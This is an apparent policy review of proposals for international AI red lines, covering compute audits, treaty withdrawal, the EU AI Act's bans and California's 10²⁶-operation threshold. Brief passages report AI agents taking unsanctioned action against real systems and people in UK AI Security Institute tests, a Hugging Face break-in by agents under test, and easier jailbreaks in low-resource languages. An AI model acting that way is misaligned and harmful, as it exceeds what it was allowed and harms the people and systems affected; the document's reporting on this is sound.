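Inspectors who find a data centre still need to know whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Researchers are working on ways to tell without reading the owner's code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia chip, including during training that the experimenter had hidden in a workload declared as answering customers' questions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data going in and out of a cluster in a way that does not require rivals to trust the same processor. This matters because neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a monitoring chip made by the other.

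*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that cheats will want to use monitored clusters, since those hold most of the world's computing power. They might disguise forbidden work as permitted work, much as people trick chatbots into answering forbidden questions. The paper also warns that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was using such a model for banned research.

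Company records offer another way to verify compliance. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". An auditor can check a developer's conduct, such as whether it ran a required test or kept a required log, even if nobody can say exactly how dangerous the model is.

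The most detailed plan for such an audit appeared in the same week. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they use their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check the figures. Each company would log every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI and human reviewers would then decide whether the job helped make AI more capable. In an example disclosure, 64% of the company's computing power goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Regulators or the companies could then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year.

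Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their audit could verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies made significant efforts to deceive them. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company reporting the 15% allowed by the cap could be using 21%, which is two-fifths more. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the company could be using about 16%. With either error, auditors could still catch a company that carried on as before, but the larger one would leave room for substantial extra research.

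Their plan includes a useful random check. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had labelled as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. If a fraction x of that computing power had really gone to capabilities research, the chance of picking at least one mislabelled project would be

1 − (1 − x)³⁰

When x is 10%, the chance is 96%. When x is 2%, it is 45%, rising to 97% after six disclosures, or about three months. A small fraud would probably come up eventually, though reviewers would still have to recognise it from the description.

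The 6% figure is a forecast about an auditing system that companies have yet to build, and it depends on several assumptions. The logs have to cover all the computing power a company uses, including any from outside. The distinction between capabilities research and everything else has to work in practice, although Dean and Larsen admit it is hard to define precisely. They also want false disclosures to carry real legal liability, but they still see a risk that executives will lie or employees will conspire without their bosses knowing. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they are "not very confident" in any particular detail.

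Dean and Larsen's plan is designed for companies whose own government wants the truth. An auditor in California can go to American courts if a company destroys its logs, but would have no authority to turn to if the American or Chinese government were running the secret project itself. The plan would therefore help national enforcement more than international enforcement, although rivals might trust each other's companies slightly more if both countries published audited figures.

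This kind of audit would still be useful for many rules. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly any restriction on AI research needs one, since a company could otherwise comply on its monitored computers and break the rule on the rest. The exceptions are very blunt rules, such as switching the chips off. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise considers a temporary pause relatively simple to enforce, because companies could be required to spend all their computing power on running existing models. Detecting any training at all is easier than determining whether 14% or 16% of it was of a prohibited kind.

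### Testing the models themselves

Many behaviour red lines concern what a system is able to do, so inspectors would have to test the model rather than rely on chip counts or logs. If it copies itself to another machine in a test, they know it has that ability, but if it doesn't, it might still do so with a more skilful tester or better software around it. A developer could also submit a weaker version for testing than the one it uses.

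Evaluators are struggling even where companies cooperate. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders cannot reliably check the leading companies' claims about safety and security. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If developers had to prove compliance before release, as the OECD post suggests, inspectors would not have to prove a violation, but they would still need to know what counts as convincing proof.

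### Punishing a great power

Even perfect inspections would not settle the penalty, F. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss how to detect violations and leave the response to others. The obvious place to take a violation is the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any sanctions against themselves.

Other countries could still impose their own penalties. The chip industry's concentration, which makes tracking possible, also lets a few governments cut off a violator's supply. This threat works better against China than against the United States, which designs most of the chips. A country that had stockpiled enough chips could also ignore the threat for a while.

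In Gan's model, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the penalty for breaking the ban is that the other side goes back to racing. The threat is credible if falling behind would be worse than the extra risk of racing. But the parties are then enforcing the ban by threatening to do what it was meant to prevent, and the threat would do little to deter a government that expected to win the resumed race.

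Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions a more ambitious idea from earlier proposals: the parties would collectively hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt it by withholding them. Finke does not assume that governments will build this, and expects that without it, the main consequence of a violation would be a bad reputation. Enforcement would then depend on the same weak pressures that critics complain about in unenforced promises.

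### Leaving the agreement legally

A country can also avoid punishment by withdrawing. Many arms treaties let a party leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the party itself decides whether they have. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. Once a withdrawal takes effect, conduct the treaty banned becomes legal for that country, so the treaty's penalties no longer apply.

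In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers how an agreement to limit the computing power used in AI training should end. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. Any party could withdraw in response to extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke mainly has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties could leave in time to stay ahead of that country.

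If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, didn't let its parties withdraw for about 14 years, and Finke counts it as a relative success. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal usually gives the parties no right to withdraw, unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A determined government could leave anyway, but it would be openly violating the treaty.

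Making an agreement harder to leave does not necessarily strengthen it. Finke argues that governments' views of AI may change quickly and that a state that has no acceptable way to leave is more likely to cheat. An announced departure is also much less dangerous than a secret one. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Its rival might have less time than that to react if the follower cheated in secret, but would have more than eight months if the follower gave four months' notice and kept to the rules until the notice expired.

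North Korea's nuclear programme shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, suspended its withdrawal before the notice period ended, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, and the Security Council has imposed sanctions, but North Korea still has the weapons. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by keeping inspectors in place until the notice period ended and by punishing a country's earlier violations even after it left.

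### Which breaches would anyone see?

Breaches are easiest to see in products on sale. If a treaty forbids chatbots to pass themselves off as human, a regulator or journalist can ask one whether it is human. The violator is usually a company, which its own government can fine or ban. The objection that nobody can enforce a red line is wrong for such products, except when a developer has published a model's weights and can no longer recall them.

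A very large training run is harder to check but also hard to hide completely. Satellites, chip sales and employees can all reveal it, and a limit set high enough would give inspectors months or years to notice. The objection is somewhat persuasive against this kind of red line, and it will become stronger as training gets cheaper. For now, a government that broke the limit could plausibly face the better than one-in-four chance of detection in the example above, if inspectors had started tracking chips before the hidden stockpiles grew.

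A covert military use of AI may leave no visible evidence. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. Armies have a good reason to make this change, because a drone that needs no radio link still works when the enemy jams the signal. Because the gain is real and detection is unlikely, no penalty that governments are likely to impose would satisfy the deterrence condition. The objection therefore defeats a ban on autonomous weapons as an enforceable rule, though the ban might still have some effect as a norm.

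A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is among the clearest red lines to define, but it would be hard to verify. However, few leaders would want to give that decision away, so the ban needs little enforcement. A ban deters violations when dF > G, where d is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from a violation. If G is close to zero, this condition holds even when d is tiny. Millions of people would notice social scoring, but other governments have little reason to impose a penalty large enough to stop it.

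The objection is strongest against a ban on AI that improves itself. A laboratory can do this work on the same computers that serve its customers, and whoever succeeds first might gain a lead that no later penalty could undo. Audits like Dean and Larsen's could make such a ban enforceable against companies in a country whose government supported it. If a great power decided to cheat, inspectors would need to find the project within months, and the other parties would need to be ready to act immediately.

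## Does prohibiting the worst make everything else look acceptable?

Critics argue that even a perfectly enforceable red line might do harm by making whatever it leaves out look safe. A government that had banned social scoring could present the rest of its surveillance as responsible, and a company whose model fell just short of a forbidden capability could advertise it as compliant.

Critics who say this may have any of four things in mind:

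- Lawyers may read a list of prohibitions as permission for everything else.
- The public may relax once it hears that the worst uses are illegal.
- Developers may aim for a level just below a threshold.
- Many small harms may add up to a large one without any of them breaking a rule.

Keeping these apart is useful because a remedy for one may not address another. For example, diplomats can add a clause to a treaty to tell lawyers how to read it, but most voters will never see that clause.

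### The laws of war

The worry about lawyers has some basis in international law. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, over a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Governments have often cited the case to argue that they may do whatever no rule forbids. A government could make this argument for a use of AI even without a treaty. If a treaty prohibited five uses, a government defending a sixth could add that the negotiators had considered the matter and chosen to stop at five.

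Jochnick and Normand made the classic statement of the broader objection in *The Legitimation of Violence* (1994). They argued that governments had deliberately written the laws of war to put military necessity ahead of humanitarian values, so the laws forbade little that armies wanted to do and made the remaining violence look just.

Their main example was the 1991 Gulf War, which had a reputation as one of the cleanest and most legal wars in history. Coalition leaders constantly invoked international law, and Jochnick and Normand thought this worked because people assume that a legal war is a humane one. They wrote that the law may even have increased the destruction in Iraq by hiding the bombing behind a "protective veil of justice". They said most independent studies put the civilian death toll above 100,000. In a well-known estimate, the demographer Beth Daponte attributed only about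 3,500 civilian deaths to the fighting itself and about 111,000 to its later effects on health, such as disease after bombs had cut off power and clean water. In a way, this strengthens the example, because the Coalition could defend an attack on a power station as lawful much more easily than an attack on a hospital.

Jochnick and Normand still thought countries might agree on effective limits on war, provided they understood how earlier limits had failed.

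Kieran Tinkler, a legal officer in the Royal Air Force, gives the main reply in the Lieber Institute's *Does International Humanitarian Law Confer Undue Legitimacy on Violence in War?* (2023). If Jochnick and Normand were right, the law would contain only rules that a competent general would follow anyway. Tinkler's counterexample is Article 51(4) of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which defines and forbids indiscriminate attacks. The rule was far stricter than military practice when governments agreed to it in 1977, and it now binds even states that never joined the Protocol.

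But Tinkler concedes that military needs have generally come before humanitarian ones. He also separates two kinds of legitimacy. Obeying the law can't make an attack morally right, but it can make people accept it. During the Kosovo campaign, NATO stressed that no one had taken more care to comply with the law in any modern conflict. Tinkler also thinks that people who exaggerate how humane the law is make the public more willing to accept conduct that those same people would call inadequate.

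Neither side has much evidence about how many people the law persuades, and Tinkler himself notes the lack of data. A reviewer in *Society and Space* similarly complains that Craig Jones's book *The War Lawyers* gives almost no examples of legal arguments persuading anyone. The reviewer adds that the United States and Israel have spent billions on military lawyers without convincing most of the world that their wars are legitimate.

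If Jochnick and Normand's theory also holds for AI, governments will accept red lines mainly on things they never wanted to do. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons seems to be an example. Such a ban might still be worth having, but it would prevent little harm, so even a little false reassurance could outweigh the benefit.

### What the EU's ban on facial recognition permits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a working set of AI red lines. It bans eight practices:

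- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or political opinions
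- live biometric identification by police in public places, such as facial recognition on street cameras

The last ban has three exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

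Civil society groups had wanted a complete ban, and many thought the exceptions were worse than a gap in the ban. When negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, said the EU had for the first time "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". Amnesty International said the EU's institutions had in effect approved "dystopian digital surveillance".

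This somewhat overstates what the legal text does. The exceptions don't themselves authorise police to do anything. A country that wants to use them must first pass its own law, which can be stricter than Article 5, and a country that passes no such law keeps the full ban. But the groups had a point about politics, because a minister who proposes live facial recognition can now show parliament a list of purposes that the EU has already accepted and instructions for making it legal.

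Critics can use the same article against a government, as they did in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Digital-rights groups argued that this violated Article 5, because attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes on the article's list. But Article 5 bans only "real-time" identification, and the Hungarian software worked from still images, so it arguably fell outside the rule. The Act allows police to search recorded footage later if they meet the conditions for "high-risk" systems.

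Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that violate it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026. The same deal postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

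For more than a year, the EU will have its bans without much of the next layer of rules, including the safeguards for searching recorded footage. This is roughly what critics of red lines fear, but it isn't good evidence that the bans caused the delay. The European Commission attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed.

### What happens when only some headlines carry a warning

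A study of fake news measures false reassurance better than anything in the debates about war or facial recognition. In one experiment for *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand asked 1,568 Americans which news headlines they would consider sharing. Some saw no warnings, while others saw the word "false" stamped on some of the false headlines.

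When no headlines carried warnings, people were willing to share 29.8% of the false ones. Putting warnings on some of the false headlines cut this to 16.1% for those headlines but raised it to 36.2% for the rest. People seem to have assumed that fact-checkers had looked at the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong.

The warnings lowered sharing of the false headlines they marked by 13.7 percentage points and raised sharing of unmarked ones by 6.4 points. If those effects stayed constant, warnings would increase sharing overall only when more than about 68% of false headlines went unmarked. This is uncomfortable for proponents of a few narrow red lines, because most harmful uses of AI would fall outside the lines and so go unmarked, including many everyday harms that lists focused on catastrophe leave out.

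The experiment also suggests a remedy. When the researchers marked some true headlines as true, people no longer took a missing label as approval, and they shared only 26.9% of the unmarked false headlines. Governments could likewise say which AI systems they have examined and cleared, so that people don't mistake an unexamined system for an approved one.

Choosing a headline is a quick, low-stakes decision, and people may think harder about an AI system that could put them out of work. The effect could also be weaker because most people won't know what an AI treaty prohibits.

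### French firms with 49 employees

Companies have a more direct reason to respond to a threshold, since staying below it saves them money. French labour law is one of the best-measured examples. When a firm reaches 50 employees, it takes on many new duties, such as setting up a works council and preparing a formal plan before large layoffs.

In a 2016 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. France had roughly two and a half times as many firms with 49 employees as with 50. Without the rule, the two numbers would be almost the same. The researchers estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, which apparently led many firms to stay small.

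Some of the firms probably weren't as small as they claimed. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later compared data from different sources and found that under-reporting explained much of the gap. An AI developer might likewise train a smaller model, or train a larger one and understate the computing power it used.

### Most new Claude models fall below the line

The nearest equivalent in American AI law is a computing-power threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, and New York's uses the same figure. Developers may exceed the threshold if they accept the duties that come with it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of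 the bill, developers that meet only the computing threshold need only publish a high-level transparency report. Companies that also have large revenues have heavier duties.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, revealed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold was meant to identify the most capable models, but it would miss several of them.

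This is probably different from what the French firms did, although it looks similar at first. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than the threshold. A company dodging the law would want as much computing power as it could get, so it would stop just short of 10²⁶. Anthropic also has little to gain from dodging, because a single model over the threshold is enough to bring a company under the law, and a commenter on the same post thinks Anthropic's largest models may well exceed it. The simplest explanation is that better methods let Anthropic build strong models with less computing power.

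Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027. A developer could release the new model well below the threshold without trying to avoid it.

Once a law defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a company whose newest model falls below that threshold can truthfully say it is not a frontier model, and people who don't follow the details may take this to mean that it is not dangerous. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models anyway, but a less careful company could use the definition as an excuse not to.

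backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about international agreements. Many proposals assume that inspectors would watch every group of computers large enough to train a dangerous model. If developers can reach the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored computers may be enough, either now or soon. That inference needs some caution, because Anthropic's researchers also use a great deal of computing power on the experiments that make efficient training possible, and a secret project might not have the same methods. But Kaplan's figures do weaken the case for any agreement that relies on one fixed number. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance around the world, so other governments could end up copying a number that is already out of date.

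### When no single incident counts

Senate Bill 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could exceed one of its limits, such as $1 billion in damage. Twenty related incidents that each did $90 million in damage would do $1.8 billion in total, but none would meet the definition.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of the Californian law with the EU's AI Act that found this sort of gap. Neither law had a way to add up related incidents that were individually too small to report, and neither required companies to report near misses. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in the other jurisdictions they studied.

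Small incidents of this kind do happen. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. That many events are much harder to dismiss as a glitch than a single one would be.

Even the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's reporting rules. Mission Local explains that this is because the rules cover a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, and OpenAI's agents were being tested. The state's Office of Emergency Services said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators, who had agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew.

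The Global Call organisers recognise the problem for harms to children from AI, which their FAQ says "are cumulative and may not be immediately visible". The FAQ proposes continuous monitoring after release. A prohibition that applies only when a single conversation is harmful would not cover a chatbot that slowly isolates a child over several months.

### How much carelessness would cancel the benefit?

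Suppose AI would cause 100 units of expected harm in a year, and a red line would remove 30 of them. That leaves 70. If companies, regulators and the public then became less careful, the remaining harm would rise by some fraction r. The red line would do net damage only if

70 × (1 + r) > 100, or r > 30/70 ≈ 43%

More generally, if a red line removes a share s of all harm, the rise that would cancel the benefit is s/(1 − s).

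| Share of harm the red line removes | Rise in the remaining harm that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

A red line that prevents a lot of harm can therefore still reduce harm overall even if it leads to a good deal of carelessness, but one that people mostly ignore has much less margin. If poor enforcement meant that the red line removed only 15 units instead of 30, an 18% rise would cancel the benefit. If governments signed a ban that changed nobody's conduct, any complacency it caused would make matters worse.

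In the headline experiment, people became about 21% more willing to share unmarked false headlines (36.2 ÷ 29.8 ≈ 1.21). If the harm left after a red line rose by the same proportion, it would cancel the benefit of a red line that removed 15% of all harm, but not one that removed 30%. The 21% figure is not an estimate for AI, but it suggests that the effect could matter for weak red lines without outweighing the benefit of good ones.

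Research on seat belts is more reassuring. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer would drive less carefully and endanger pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this using American seat-belt laws and reported in 2003 that the laws had reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign of more careless driving.

Researchers could test whether AI red lines make everything else look acceptable by comparing police forces before and after Article 5 took effect. If European forces searched recorded footage much more after the ban on live recognition, and similar forces elsewhere didn't, that would support the critics. Companies' records could show whether they cut back testing on models that fell just below a threshold. A survey could tell half its participants that governments had banned the most dangerous AI, then ask everyone how much further regulation they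 wanted.

No published study seems to have measured this for AI. Schwab and colleagues give figures from the AI Incident Database showing that reported incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. That is more than the 43% in the example, but people also used AI far more in 2025 and journalists paid more attention to it. So few red lines are in force anywhere that they can hardly have caused most of the increase.

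### Can better rules prevent complacency?

Proponents reply that red lines set a minimum and were never meant to replace other rules. The Global Call's letter asks for red lines that "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments". This fairly describes what the organisers want, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt the other rules. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models in any jurisdiction they mapped outside the EU. They argue that governments can close such gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

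The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November, about a year after Senate Bill 53 passed. This is encouraging evidence that a first law does not reliably make politicians complacent.

Treaty drafters can address the legal inference by writing that silence does not mean permission. Article 5 of the AI Act, for example, ends by stating that it does not affect prohibitions under other EU law. The laws of war have had a similar provision since 1899, the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of the principles of international law where the written rules are silent. Tinkler points out that diplomats wrote it to end a dispute between large and small countries, and that compassion had little to do with it. Lawyers can still cite it, but its vagueness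 makes it a much weaker argument than an explicit ban.

Warning levels below the red line would do more to discourage developers from settling just under it. A company might have to notify its government at one level, admit outside testers at a higher one and pause at a third. Spreading the costs across levels also weakens the incentive to stop just short of any one of them. A company will give up as much as $10 million in value to avoid crossing a single line that costs it $10 million, but no more than $2 million to avoid any one of five steps that cost $2 million each.

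The levels would have to measure the right thing, because a developer whose models improve while using less computing power could stay below all five. California's law provides for this by having the state's Department of Technology advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

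## Do red lines against catastrophe neglect people harmed by AI today?

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. A treaty against self-replicating AI would not have helped him. Many human-rights organisations and researchers fear that governments preoccupied with future catastrophes will neglect the people AI is already harming.

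The best-known version of this complaint dates from March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied. The letter had cited their paper on the dangers of large language models, but they thought it focused on the wrong risks. They wrote that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present", and listed exploited workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that helped the companies. They also wanted the migrants, artists and gig workers already affected by AI to have a say in regulating it.

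They replied that attention is limited, that talk of catastrophe flatters AI companies, and that nobody asks the people affected where the lines belong. Human-rights organisations have since argued that existing law already contains many of the prohibitions campaigners present as new. Each of these arguments needs its own evidence. For example, a survey can show whether people have stopped caring about present harms, but not whether mass surveillance is already illegal.

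### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

*Nature*'s editors took up the argument about attention later in 2023. In an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, they urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. They published their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its potential benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms throughout.

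This result is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But reading a few headlines is different from living through years of coverage, and people can worry about two problems at once more easily than a minister can find parliamentary time for two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result does not show what happens to political agendas, research funding or regulators' attention.

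Experts don't seem fixated on catastrophe either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked each to choose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

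Laws offer a more direct test of political attention. In an August 2026 study of 20 jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues counted the provisions that call for an assessment of AI's wider risks. Of these, 21 mentioned fundamental rights, 11 mentioned loss of control, and 11 mentioned weapons of mass destruction. Fear of catastrophe clearly does not dominate these rules, though nobody knows what governments would have written if they had never heard of existential risk.

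Diplomats' time is scarcer. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, lasted only two days. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, complain that the meeting largely left out domestic surveillance and the use of AI in war. They object that it assumed more access to AI was desirable and put discussions of AI's opportunities ahead of safety and human rights. They don't blame people who worry about extinction. If they are right, enthusiastic talk about economic development took up time that campaigners on both present harms and catastrophe wanted.

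### Who gains from talk of catastrophe?

An investor who hears that a product might end civilisation will also infer that it is extremely powerful. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues, from the perspective of the global South, that when wealthy groups in the North call existential risk the most important risk, they encourage investment in the digital economy while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It gives the example of misinformation in Kenya, which was a serious problem even before large language models. But it does not recommend that governments dismiss existential risk altogether.

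The companies' incentives are a good reason to distrust their warnings, but they don't prove the warnings false. It helps to consider people who give something up by speaking, such as the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he warned that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. That suggests the fear inside the companies is sincere, though it may still be mistaken.

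A general warning does a company no harm and may impress its customers, but a prohibition could stop it from selling something. The charge of flattery is therefore stronger against executives who issue warnings than against a campaign for binding limits. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI didn't sign the Global Call.

### Who gets to draw the lines?

The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a day-long meeting in Geneva on 8 July. The Initiative brings together technology companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors. Of the 180 attendees, 70 were from civil society and 17 from industry. In a session on red lines, participants said the lines should come from international human rights law and draw on the knowledge of affected communities.

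This would change what counts as unacceptable. Participants argued that the scale of a practice can make it objectionable, as with the building of very large data centres. A town might accept one such centre but run short of water after the fifth. They also wanted governments to act on the harms that human-rights groups had already documented instead of waiting for scientists to agree. The objection that red lines are premature is weak here because these harms don't have to be forecast.

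The campaign's FAQ instead leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Few of the scientists and diplomats involved are likely to live in neighbourhoods targeted by predictive policing software. The Global Call's signatories do include Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; Paradigm Initiative, an African digital-rights group; and Digital Futures Lab, where Aneja and Gupta work. But the letter contains no red lines, so signing it did not involve helping to choose them.

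Consulting more widely could also improve the red lines against catastrophe. Speakers in another session at the Geneva meeting said people can jailbreak models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards) much more easily in languages with little online text. A developer who tests only in English whether a model will help make a biological weapon may therefore miss a serious problem. People who speak those languages and use the models every day are well placed to find it.

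### Does human rights law already forbid it?

Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) distinguishes harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is enough. The organisation wants red lines for the second kind. It says these red lines would create no new obligations, because states must already show that any restriction of people's rights is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

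Governments have repeatedly accepted the principle that AI must respect human rights. IAPP's *UN adopts first AI resolution focused on safety* (2024) reports that a General Assembly resolution with more than 120 co-sponsors called on countries to stop using AI in ways that violate human rights law. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted without a vote its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI and human rights. It affirms that international law applies from an AI system's design to its use, and La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) summarises it as requiring a ban on any application that fails to respect human rights. The legal scholar Yuval Shany welcomed the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* but thought it fell short in several ways.

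This argument shows that a red line on surveillance has a respectable legal basis, but not that it would be redundant. International law forbids torture absolutely, but it lets governments limit privacy if they can show that the limits are necessary and proportionate. A red line is meant to end that kind of case-by-case weighing. A government could vote for all these resolutions and still defend its network of cameras as a proportionate response to crime, but it couldn't use that defence under a ban on mass surveillance.

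Existing law has other gaps. Human rights treaties bind states, and the UN's guiding principles for business are not legally binding, although Global Partners Digital describes human rights law as binding on companies too. The law is also difficult to apply to an AI system that copies itself without permission. Lawyers could argue that states must protect the right to life against such a system, but it is hard to say whose rights it has violated before it does any damage.

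### Mass surveillance and the six domains

The charge of neglect is mostly wrong about what the Global Call published. The letter warns of "systematic human rights violations". The FAQ's examples include a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring, which the organisers say all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted. Another example would ban AI systems from generating child sexual abuse material or helping anyone covertly manipulate children. Developers of AI for children would also have to assess its effect on children's rights before releasing it.

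The charge is fairer to what came next. After a series of workshops, the campaign reported that participants had converged on six domains for red lines:

- mass manipulation
- children's safety
- loss of control
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons

The six domains include manipulation and harm to children, which are happening now. But they omit mass surveillance, which differs from most of them because the culprit is usually a government. The organisers still give surveillance as an example in the FAQ, but a diplomat who started from the six domains would have no obvious place to put it.

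The omission was avoidable. Participants at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, the expert meeting run by The Future Society, wanted red lines in seven domains, including human rights and justice. A session for parliamentarians organised by the IPU, the global organisation of national parliaments, came closer to the campaign's narrower list. The main concerns in its summary were cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control.

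### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

The study by Schwab and colleagues allows a comparison of these lists with actual law. The researchers examined nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which they counted as home to a frontier AI developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills for rules relevant to general-purpose AI. They read the original texts, coded each provision separately and recorded where they had looked for a rule and found none. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

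Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, 90 concerned how people use AI, 24 concerned what a system can do, and 13 banned a harmful result however it came about.

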